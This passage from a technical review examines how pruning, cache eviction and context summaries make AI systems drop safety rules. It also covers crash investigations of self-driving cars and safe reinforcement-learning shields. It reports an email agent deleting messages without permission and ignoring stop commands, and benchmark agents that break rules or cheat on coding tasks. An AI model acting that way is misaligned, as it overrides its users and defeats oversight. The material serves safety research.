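A class counts as unevenly affected if its accuracy changed significantly more or less than average accuracy did. An image counts as changed if the pruned networks' most common answer differs from that of the unpruned networks. At 90% sparsity, average accuracy fell by four points, but the most common answer changed for about 10% of the images.

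The numbers in the 30% row may be mostly noise. With a significance threshold of 0.05, about 50 of the 1,000 classes would appear affected by chance. Storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32, which hardly affects accuracy, also produced 58 affected classes and 2,019 changed images. The numbers at 70% and 90% are too large to explain this way.

Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of the images. About 44% of the images on which compression changed the network's answer required a fine distinction, such as between two species of crab, compared with 9% of the others. The changed images were also more likely to show several objects, and 20% of them had a wrong or inadequate official label, so a changed answer is not always a worse one. Still, compression could also change the answer for an image of a person half hidden behind a pallet, which is difficult and contains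 several objects.

Pruning also made the networks more sensitive to distribution shift. On images with one kind of added noise, networks pruned to 90% sparsity had 40% lower accuracy than unpruned networks.

### Why small groups can lose more

In *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in a network that classified faces by ethnicity. As pruning increased, the network's accuracy held steady or rose for the largest group, which made up 42% of the data, but dropped sharply for the smallest, which made up 7%.

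They explain this with an upper limit on how much a group's loss (its average error score) can grow. If pruning moves the weights by a total distance d, the increase for group a is at most about

‖gₐ‖ · d + ½ · λₐ · d²

Here gₐ is the gradient of the group's own loss, or how quickly that loss changes as the weights change. λₐ measures how sharply the loss curves, and it tends to be large for groups with many examples close to the boundary between two answers.

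Small groups tend to have large gradients because training stops when the gradients of all groups, weighted by size, cancel out. If two groups make up 93% and 7% of the data, the smaller group's gradient must be about 13 times as large. If people are present in only one of the cart's 10,000 situations, the factor is 9,999. The formula gives only a maximum, so this doesn't prove that pruning will harm the small group, but the group has much less protection.

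Tran and colleagues reduced the disparity by penalizing differences between groups during training. *Balancing Act* (2023) proposes measuring how much accuracy each group loses and constraining the losses to be about equal. Both methods require someone to define the groups and have enough examples of each. Quantization (storing weights with fewer bits) may be a safer way to save memory than pruning. In Hooker and colleagues' tests, the most aggressive quantization affected 119 classes unevenly, compared with 637 for 90% pruning. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites two direct comparisons in language models that also found pruning riskier.

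### Newer evidence from language and vision models

Rarity does not reliably predict what compression removes. Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, repeated the 2019 test on text with two older kinds of language model and eight pruning methods. Again, the losses fell mainly on a subset of examples, and this did not show in average accuracy. But apart from the most common class, the affected examples were spread across common and rare classes. They tended to be longer and more complex texts.

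*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 compression methods on three models with eight or nine billion parameters. Mild compression preserved well-known and obscure facts at similar rates. Harsher compression reduced accuracy on well-known facts by a larger proportion, though the models still recalled them more accurately than obscure ones. This is evidence against the idea that compression always removes rare knowledge first. The compressed models also often stayed confident in answers that had become wrong, so a safeguard that relies on low confidence to detect errors could miss them.

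Pruning a model can harm its performance in some languages much more than in others. In Wen, Sun and colleagues' *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026), removing half the weights of Qwen3-8B with WANDA reduced its accuracy on open questions by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. Much of the damage did not show up in multiple-choice tests. Of the Swahili questions that the original model got right in both formats, the pruned model failed 39% in the open format but still picked the right option from a list. In these cases, the right answer had usually dropped a few places in the model's ranking. Adding one worked example to the prompt reduced the gap between the original and pruned models in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5.

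Some models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) describes deleting the least-used experts as a common way to shrink such a model. *Generic Expert Coverage for Pruning Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) warns that any single importance score can favor experts that matter most on average over those that support less frequent but important behavior. It proposes keeping experts that together cover different types of text.

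There is less evidence for models that process images. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a model that, with 30% of its parameters removed, counted three fruits correctly but called the mangosteens purple onions. With more pruning, it also got the count wrong. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that research on compressing these models does not systematically report what kinds of errors remain. None of these studies measures whether a compressed model still detects rare hazards.

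### Deleting parts of the camera image

Vision-language models divide each image into small patches and turn them into tokens, the units that the language model processes. Driving and robot models have to react quickly, so developers score each token's importance and delete the ones that seem unimportant. *ActPrune* (2026) lists several sources for this score: the visual content of the patch, the attention the model gives it, how much the patch has changed since the last frame, and the robot's own actions.

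Each kind of score can miss a hazard. A person standing still doesn't change between frames, so a score based only on change would be low. *Prune2Drive* (2025) selects patches that differ from one another. It reports that large objects of a single color kept few tokens because their patches look alike. Its examples are an orange bus and three white vehicles.

*ST-Prune* (2026) describes a driving scene in which models using two other pruning methods answered that there was no risk to the car. With the paper's own method, the model identified the dangerous vehicle and located it fairly accurately. The developers chose this single scene to illustrate an advantage of their method, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

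Pruning does better in tests on ordinary tasks. *SAFE-Pruner* (2026) predicts which image regions will matter in later stages of processing, to avoid deleting them too early. It made robot models up to 1.89 times as fast with a negligible loss in task success. The prediction relies partly on earlier frames, which are little help when a person has just walked into view. *When and What to Prune?* (2026) reports that a robot with pruning behaved much as before in grasping and stacking tasks, but warns that pruning may remove visual evidence needed in rare situations.

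### Deleting parts of a model's stored context

A language model's context is the text it is working with, including its instructions, the conversation and any documents. For each token, the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This key-value cache grows with the text, and many systems delete entries to save memory. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, compared five methods:

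| Method | Tokens it keeps |
|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | The first few and the most recent |
| H2O | Those with the most attention so far |
| TOVA | Those with the highest attention values |
| SnapKV | Those that the last few tokens attend to most |
| K-Norm | Those with small keys, which tend to attract more attention |

None of these scores measures what would happen if the model violated an instruction. A rule about what to do when a person appears may receive little attention from the model until a person appears.

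Chen and colleagues tested two models on prompts with several instructions and found that, as compression increased, some instructions lost their effect much sooner than others. In one experiment, the prompt contained a confidentiality rule followed by a task instruction. With more compression, the models kept performing the task well but stopped following the rule. The compression methods had deleted more of the rule's tokens than of the task's. Reversing the order of the two instructions shifted much of the damage to the task.

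They tested two remedies at the same overall compression. One protects chosen tokens from deletion, and the other deletes the same fraction of each instruction. For example, if a 100-token rule and a 900-token task description must fit into 500 tokens, the second remedy keeps 50 tokens of the rule. Both remedies improved the average of task performance and confidentiality for all five compression methods. With StreamingLLM on Llama 3, the gain was about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but with K-Norm it was close to zero.

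Protecting text by its position is simpler. *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need* (2026) found that every method it tested gave near-zero output quality under aggressive compression unless the start and end of the prompt were protected. But this doesn't protect a rule in the middle of the prompt.

*Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* (2026) guarantees a limit on how often compression makes the model do worse on a request. If one request in 10,000 involves a person, a limit of 1% would still allow the model to fail on all of them.

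### The deleted emails

When an agent's history no longer fits into its context, the agent's software usually replaces it with a summary, a process called compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that information left out of the summary doesn't reach the model in later steps.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, reported that an agent running on the open-source assistant OpenClaw had started deleting emails without permission. Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". Screenshots show Yue repeatedly telling the agent to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 PM, while it kept running commands. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced Yue's account on his blog.

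The cause is less certain. Yue wrote that the request had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. This is plausible, but the screenshots don't establish it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* also quotes Yue as saying that Yue had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions Yue could find, but might have missed something. A lost instruction also wouldn't explain why the agent carried on after new messages told it to stop.

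Accounts of the damage differ too. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds of deleted emails, but in a machine-written summary. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only a reported attempt to delete emails.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with a different agent and a simulated inbox. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The instruction was missing from the summary in 28 of these.

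The instruction survived in only 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 37% of the sessions where the instruction was missing and 8% of those where it survived. This supports the mechanism Yue proposed, though it can't show what happened in Yue's inbox. When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In at least one session, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, which may explain some of the remaining deletions.

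### Which rules survive a summary

In *Governance Decay*, Shiyang Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine tasks in which a user eventually requests something that an earlier rule forbids. With the full history, no model broke a rule. After the history was compacted into a summary, models broke a rule in 30% of cases. In a sample of 81 compacted sessions, models broke no rules when the summary had kept the rule, but did in 40% of sessions when it had not.

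One model broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that omitted it, and obeyed again when Chen put the rule back. The model always obeyed the rule in a long, uncompressed context, so a long history alone didn't cause the violations.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organization, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, but by only 6 for general safety norms. Models learn in training not to disclose a customer's social security number, so they don't need that rule in the context. A local rule like "stop if anybody is in the guarded area" may appear only in the context.

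Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied more capable models on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and two after the tenth, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a lost rule rarely returns. The models varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7.

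The two models with the largest context windows scored about the same however often their contexts were compacted, so a developer who looked only at scores wouldn't notice the missing rules. An agent can reread its files to find out what it is building, but the files won't contain a rule that was given only in the conversation. The study doesn't show that losing the rules caused cheating, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

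In 44 real programming sessions, summaries omitted 6.2% of the users' feature requests but 36.8% of their instructions about what not to do or touch. Overall, the summaries kept 81% of the users' constraints, compared with an average of 17% in Wang and colleagues' main tests. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller models and typically stated a constraint once, at the start of about 100,000 tokens of unrelated text, so the 17% figure is closer to a stress-test result than to an estimate for everyday use.

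### Keeping rules out of the summary

The most direct remedy is to store rules separately and add them back after every compaction. When Chen did this, using about 47 tokens, violations returned to 0% in all seven models. Putting a rule in the system message, which many agents preserve in full, also prevented the increase in violations.

This works if someone has already identified the rules. Wang and colleagues automated that step with a small language model that reads each user message and copies any lasting constraint to a list. The list retained 90–95% of the constraints. Compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96% on a two-choice test, where guessing would score 50%.

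Their program reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a rule in a policy document that the agent opened itself. It also looks for instructions, but safety-critical information often isn't phrased as an instruction. If a user tells a warehouse agent that the guarded area is now open, the message contains no constraint to copy, and a summary written while the area is empty may not mention that it is open.

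## What investigations of deployed systems found

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations, benchmarks and recorded data. No doctor used the pneumonia models on patients, and the cause of the deleted emails is uncertain. Official crash investigations come closer to showing how systems fail in use, because investigators can often obtain a vehicle's sensor and software records from the seconds before impact.

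Even with such data, the cause can be hard to establish. If the warehouse cart drives at a person in the guarded area, training may have given the person sensor no weight (a learned omission). An engineer may have written a rule that doesn't use the sensor (a designed omission). Or the sensor may have reported that the area was empty (a perceptual omission). A bystander couldn't tell these causes apart, but the repair depends on the cause, since better training data won't fix a broken sensor.

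### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo SUV testing Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the crash and found that the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

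The software sorted objects into vehicles, bicycles, pedestrians and "other". It predicted an object's path from its class and its previous positions. For example, it expected a vehicle to follow its lane, while it treated "other" objects as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the object's previous positions, so it could no longer work out how the object was moving. This is what it made of the woman:

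| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
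| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

This rule is a kind of state abstraction. Each time an object's class changed, the rule merged situations that differed only in the object's past movement, so it treated a person walking toward the car's lane the same as one standing still.

The lost time mattered because the car could have stopped if it had started braking at any point up to about 2.5 seconds before impact. It was still 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact, and stopping from 45 mph takes about 140 feet within the limits Uber had set for automatic braking.

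Uber's software recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme maneuvers. By the end of the delay, the braking the system permitted could not prevent a collision. In that situation, the system was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, not to brake hard to make the collision less severe. The car was going 39 mph when the operator grabbed the wheel, 0.02 seconds before the collision.

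The NTSB attributes the failure to recognize the woman to a design that made no allowance for jaywalking. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks, but it could still predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians and observed their speed. It never classified the woman consistently, and two hand-written rules made this perceptual failure much worse. A classifier trained mostly on pedestrians at crosswalks could fail in a similar way, but the NTSB's explanation concerns the design, not the training data.

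The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the inattention of the operator, who was looking at a cell phone and would probably have had time to react otherwise. Uber's test vehicles had driven the same route about 50,000 times. Those trips tested the software together with a person who was supposed to brake when it failed, so they aren't strong evidence that the software could handle the route alone.

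Volvo's emergency braking system, which can detect pedestrians, was off because both companies considered it incompatible with Uber's. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's path and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the object's classification changes. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber had also changed many other things, so even if the claim is right, it doesn't show how much keeping the tracking history contributed to the earlier braking.

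### The collision in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and knocked her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped with her underneath, and then drove on, dragging her about 20 feet. She was severely injured.

Cruise commissioned a technical review from the engineering firm Exponent and published it with redactions. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) used the review to reconstruct the events.

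A woman stepped into a crosswalk 7.9 seconds before a Cruise car hit her. A machine-learning model in the car predicted that she would be out of the car's lane by the time it arrived. The car therefore accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing in front of it, although California's traffic rules require drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to a learned omission. The woman was in plain view and correctly classified, but the car didn't slow down for her because of a learned prediction that she would leave the lane in time. That prediction was correct, and the decision to speed up based on it may have come from a hand-written rule.

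The cause of the next omission is less clear. With 4.8 seconds left, the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for that possibility. Its programmers may not have included a check for collisions between other road users, or a learned component may have been trained on too few examples of them. Koopman's timeline is compatible with both explanations.

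A Nissan hit a pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The Cruise software lost track of her about a second after the first impact and then detected her only intermittently. She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had braked immediately, but it sent the braking command half a second later, in response to an obstacle it had not identified.

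The failure that followed was mainly perceptual. The software misread the impact as a side collision and started to pull over 0.05 seconds after the car had stopped. A camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. The car stopped again because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

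As in Tempe, the software had recorded the most important fact a few seconds earlier but did not use it. Koopman argues that when a pedestrian has probably just been hit and the car then loses track of them, it should at least need a remote operator's approval before moving again.

Cruise employees disagreed and called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Exponent's findings partly support the company. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that, according to Exponent, the car had accurately tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and the Nissan's driver caused the second impact by launching her into the car's path. But Exponent also concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

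The aftermath shows how much outsiders depend on what a company chooses to disclose. According to a law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before the company briefed officials on October 3. Cruise didn't point out the dragging in its first meetings with its main regulators. It relied on a video to show it, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video.

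### Waymo and the stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around its front and along its other side while students were getting off.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation in October after a media report that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency judged it likely that similar incidents had happened before (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

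NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that Waymo first explained the Atlanta incident by saying that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible. In December, Waymo recalled the software, and its description of the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) was more general.

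Waymo's cars are designed to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Afterward, a car that was stopped or stopping for a school bus sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way. The design had not caused this problem before the release.

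In these cases, the software detected the bus and responded to it. It treated the stop signal as relevant but gave another consideration higher priority. The two had apparently seldom conflicted before August, so their order of priority had made little difference. This resembles the cart whose two sensors always agreed in training. Waymo doesn't say in the recall report whether the new prediction method was learned.

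In School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, the transportation director of Austin's school district says that the cars treat a school bus like a stop sign. The priority rule that Waymo describes would produce this behavior. It could easily be mistaken for a wrong goal learned in training, because a learner might pick up "stop, then go" as a proxy from stop signs.

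Waymo changed its software to prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way. It installed the fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, 2025. Waymo reported that the problem had led to 12 citations and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company considered the fix sufficient and declined Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts.

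### Did the violations stop?

The Austin district reported five more violations in a November 20 memo. This was weak evidence that the fix had failed, since some cars didn't get it until November 17. But by late January 2026, the district had documented 23 violations, and its spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that violations had continued after the recall.

One of the later incidents had a different cause. On January 12, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

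In this case, the software stopped the car and sent a remote worker a query about the right feature. The worker made the mistake, and changing the software's priorities would not have prevented it.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA has not yet determined whether these violations came from the original defect, wrong answers by remote workers, or something else.

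The size of the problem is also unclear. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential. It also quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer vacation, and a violation doesn't always lead to a citation. The first violation Waymo knew of, in September 2025, did not.

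Austin's school buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all of them by human drivers. Whether Waymo's cars do better or worse than human drivers depends on how many stopped buses they meet. The 23 violations would be a failure rate of 4.6% if the cars met 500 stopped buses, but only 0.05% if they met 50,000. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters.

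### A child near a school

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off time. According to NHTSA (2026), the child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo said the child suffered minor injuries. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

The SUV may have hidden the child until it was too late to stop, which would make this a limit of the sensors. But the surroundings could have indicated the risk earlier. Once a child is in front of a car, braking is the best action whether or not a school is nearby. The school matters a few seconds earlier, when the car chooses its speed. The cart faced the same problem when it had to choose between two ramps.

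A recording of the collision can't show whether the school affected the software's decisions. Investigators would have to compare the car's speed with the speed the same software chooses on a similar street with no school and no children. If the speeds were the same, they would still need to find out whether training or a rule was the reason.

### Why learned omissions are hard to find

None of these investigations has confirmed that a system learned to ignore a safety-critical feature. The documented failures mostly involve rules that people wrote, errors in perception, or both. Direct field evidence for learned irrelevance is therefore weak, and much weaker than the experimental evidence.

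Investigators are much more likely to find a designed omission than a learned one. They can read a rule such as "discard the tracking history when the class changes", or ask the engineer who wrote it, but a learned weight close to zero doesn't appear in any design document. To establish that training caused the system to ignore a feature, they would need to know how often the feature varied in the training data, and to rerun the recorded scene with only that feature changed.

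NHTSA asked Waymo for the paths that its software had planned and predicted in each incident, and for an explanation of the software's decisions. This information should help separate perception errors from planning errors. But in its 12 numbered requests, NHTSA did not ask how often stopped school buses appeared in the training data.

Accident reports also can't show how common any of these omissions is, because investigators choose cases that involve harm or a visible violation. They don't investigate when a car correctly ignores a plastic bag, or when it ignores something important and, by luck, nothing bad happens.

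Operators point to their overall safety records. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports the company's figures of 100 million driverless miles and, compared with human drivers, 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo also claims 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. These are the company's own comparisons, but the differences are large enough to be good evidence that the cars handle ordinary traffic well.

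Crash statistics are poor evidence about rare situations. Waymo says the school bus violations that led to its recall caused no collisions. If so, its crash statistics would have been the same if its cars had stopped correctly for every bus.

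## Abstractions designed to keep safety information

A state abstraction based only on reward omits harm that doesn't reduce the agent's reward. Several methods therefore keep a separate record of harm, or of how close the agent is to causing it.

### Two aisles with the same reward

Suppose the cart reaches a junction where it can take the left or right aisle to its drop-off point. The aisles are equally long, and a delivery through either is worth 8 points. People work in the left aisle on half of all days and in the right aisle on the other half. A sensor reports which aisle is occupied, but the reward doesn't take people into account.

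Going left and going right both have a Q\*-value of 8, whatever the sensor reports. A rule that merges states with equal Q\*-values will therefore merge the two versions of the junction, and the cart has to follow the same policy every day. If it goes left with probability p, the chance that it drives past people is

0.5 · p + 0.5 · (1 − p) = 0.5

So it passes people on half of its trips, whatever p is. With separate states, it could always take the empty aisle without losing reward, but no policy on the merged states can do that.

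Walsh and colleagues cautiously keep every feature that some source task needed, but this approach would still drop the sensor, because no task with this kind of reward needs it. Abel's bound on lost reward doesn't help either, since the cart loses no reward.

The usual way to represent harm separately is a constrained MDP. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) defines it as an ordinary MDP with a cost function C and a threshold d. The agent maximizes its expected reward, but only among policies that satisfy

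E[Σ γᵗ · C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)] ≤ d

Suppose each trip past people has a cost of 1 and d is 0.1. If we ignore the discount, the cart may pass people on at most 10% of its trips, and it cannot meet that limit after the merge. The fix is to merge states only if they have the same expected cost as well as the same expected reward. Going left has a cost of 1 on some days and 0 on others, so the two versions of the junction stay separate.

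The limit on cost may force the agent to follow a policy other than the one with the highest reward, so it isn't enough for the costs to match under that policy alone. A safer version takes the strictest of the five merging rules and also requires every action to have the same immediate cost in both states.

The agent's input may also need to include how much cost it has already caused. *SCPO* (2023) describes a simulated ball that incurs a cost whenever it exceeds a certain speed. The same position and speed can be acceptable early in a run and a violation later, once the ball has used up its allowed cost. The ball learned to hold a constant speed when it had the running total as an extra input, but sped up and then slowed down without it.

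An engineer might prefer to subtract a penalty for harm from the reward, as in the earlier examples. This would distinguish the two versions of the junction, but it can fail elsewhere because gains and losses cancel out. If the penalty for hitting a person is 100, a fast aisle with a reward of 13 and a 5% chance of hitting someone has a value of 13 − (0.05 × 100) = 8, the same as a slow, empty aisle with a reward of 8. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* warns that equal values can hide different immediate rewards and different futures.

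The same paper proves that safety properties carry over between the original system and the merged one if the merge preserves the agent's observations and the probability of moving to each merged state. The safety property has to be defined in terms of those observations, so if they contain nothing about people, "never drive at a person" can't be stated. The result also requires an exact match, so it doesn't apply to a merge of two aisles with collision risks of 1% and 1.01%.

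### Drawing boxes around known dangers

In *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, Ji and Filieri (2023) build an abstraction mainly to separate safe states from unsafe ones. Their agent starts with no knowledge of its environment. When it enters an unsafe state, that state is labeled "unsafe" and the attempt ends.

The method treats each state as a point in space and looks for the smallest set of boxes that contains every unsafe point the agent has found. The boxes may also contain safe points, up to a set limit (5% in three of the four test tasks and 15% in the other). As a result, every explored unsafe state maps to an unsafe abstract state, though some safe states can too.

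The method keeps the number of abstract states small by merging neighboring boxes that have the same label, provided each action has nearly the same chance of leading to safe and to unsafe regions from either box. This tends to produce large regions far from known danger and small ones near it.

If the agent violates its safety requirement too often, training in the real environment pauses. The method then searches the abstract states for counterexamples, which are minimal sets of states and actions that together lead to an unacceptable chance of harm. It uses recorded moves to build small simulations of these counterexamples, and the agent practices in them, with a penalty for every unsafe state, before returning to the real environment.

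| Task | Original states | Abstract states | Safety rate, standard learner | Safety rate, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 3,200 | 30 | 29.9% | 57.2% |
| Slippery frozen lake | 64 | 50 | 33.9% | 44.3% |
| Continuous grid | Infinite | 41 | 54.8% | 68.7% |
| Mars rover | Infinite | 149 | 68.1% | 77.5% |

The safety rates cover all of training. Rewards were similar or slightly higher with the new method, except in the Mars task, where they fell from 0.947 to 0.86. The safety rate rose by an average of 40.3% in relative terms. The paper's abstract describes this as a 40.3% reduction in violations, but by the table's figures, violations fell by about 29% on average.

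The guarantee covers only unsafe states that the agent has explored. The method initially treats the entire state space as safe, and the agent discovers an unsafe state only by visiting it. After training in the locked warehouse, every state with a person in the guarded area would still be labeled safe. If the area were open, the cart would have to hit a person, real or simulated, before the method drew its first box. A box can also cover unexplored states close to a known danger, but this doesn't help with a kind of danger that the agent has never encountered.

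Ji and Filieri let a developer supply an initial abstraction. An engineer who knows what the person sensor is for could therefore label the relevant states unsafe before the cart first moves.

### Shields

A shield blocks actions that would violate a stated safety requirement. For the cart, the requirement might be "never move while a person is in the guarded area". If the policy chooses "go" while C is 1, the shield allows only "wait", so the cart stops even if the policy ignores C.

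Many requirements can't be absolute because, for example, a person may step out from behind a shelf at any time. The shield then requires the probability of such events. With exact probabilities, it can compute which actions keep the total risk below a limit. In practice, developers have to estimate the probabilities from samples, and an estimate can be too low.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimated probability with an interval that contains the true value with high confidence. Its shield calculates risk using the worst probabilities within these intervals. It starts with a budget, the permitted chance of ever violating the requirement, and allows an action only if the worst-case risk afterwards fits the remaining budget.

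Suppose the risk budget is 1%, and the cart will hit anyone who steps out while it crosses an aisle. Nobody stepped out in 100 simulated crossings. The simple estimate of the risk is therefore zero, and a shield that relies on it lets the cart cross. The 95% interval extends to 3.6%, so the robust shield blocks the crossing. After 1,000 uneventful crossings, the interval extends only to 0.37%, and the robust shield allows it.

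The shield can work with a finite set of abstract states instead of the full state. Each abstract state has its own safety label and transition probabilities, but the states merged into it can differ in reward. The abstraction at the junction, by contrast, kept the reward and lost the information about people.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove two main results about such shields:

- If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that the shield allows meets the safety requirement, both during training and afterwards.
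- The shield costs little reward compared with the best safe policy, provided that the sequence of abstract states and actions always determines the exact sequence of original states, and that the intervals are narrow enough.

If the condition about sequences fails, the shield may block a policy that is safe only because of details that the merge removed. This reduces reward, but the safety guarantee still holds.

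The experiments compared shields on three simulated tasks, one based on Pac-Man, with two versions of each task. The robust shields met the required safety level throughout, while shields based on simple estimates often fell short of it with small and medium samples. With very few samples, the intervals were sometimes too wide to construct a robust shield. Each measurement used only 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the results are a useful check, but the proof is much stronger evidence.

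The proof depends on assumptions about events that never occurred in the samples, because no number of samples can show that an event is impossible. In the experiments, the researchers assumed either that the developer knows which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. If that minimum is 1%, about 370 uneventful crossings are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that nobody ever steps out. If the true probability is one in 10,000, the assumption is false, and the shield will treat a real danger as impossible.

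The intervals are also valid only for the environment the samples came from, so samples from a locked warehouse can't support a shield for an open one.

### Adding the distance to danger

Developers can give the policy more information about risk instead of blocking actions. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) train a second network to predict how many actions separate the current state from an unsafe one. The network outputs a probability for each range of distances, and a probability that the agent stays safe for the whole period the prediction covers. The policy receives these probabilities as extra features.

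The training labels come from the agent's own history. If an attempt ended in an unsafe state, the method labels each earlier state with its distance, the number of steps left before the unsafe state. If the attempt ended safely, every state gets the maximum distance.

A small grid world shows why keeping safety information can help. The agent has to cross an island without entering the water. After early accidents, a standard agent learned to expect low rewards everywhere, so it moved back and forth between a few cells near the start. When the researchers added the distance to the nearest water as an input, the agent learned which cells were risky and reached the goal.

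In larger tasks, the agent had to learn the distances itself. This table gives the total number of times a simulated hand dropped a pen during training, and the total cost of collisions in a driving simulator, for four existing safe-learning algorithms:

| Algorithm | Drops, original | Drops, with distances | Driving cost, original | Driving cost, with distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6,667 | 4,797 | 2,715 | 1,997 |
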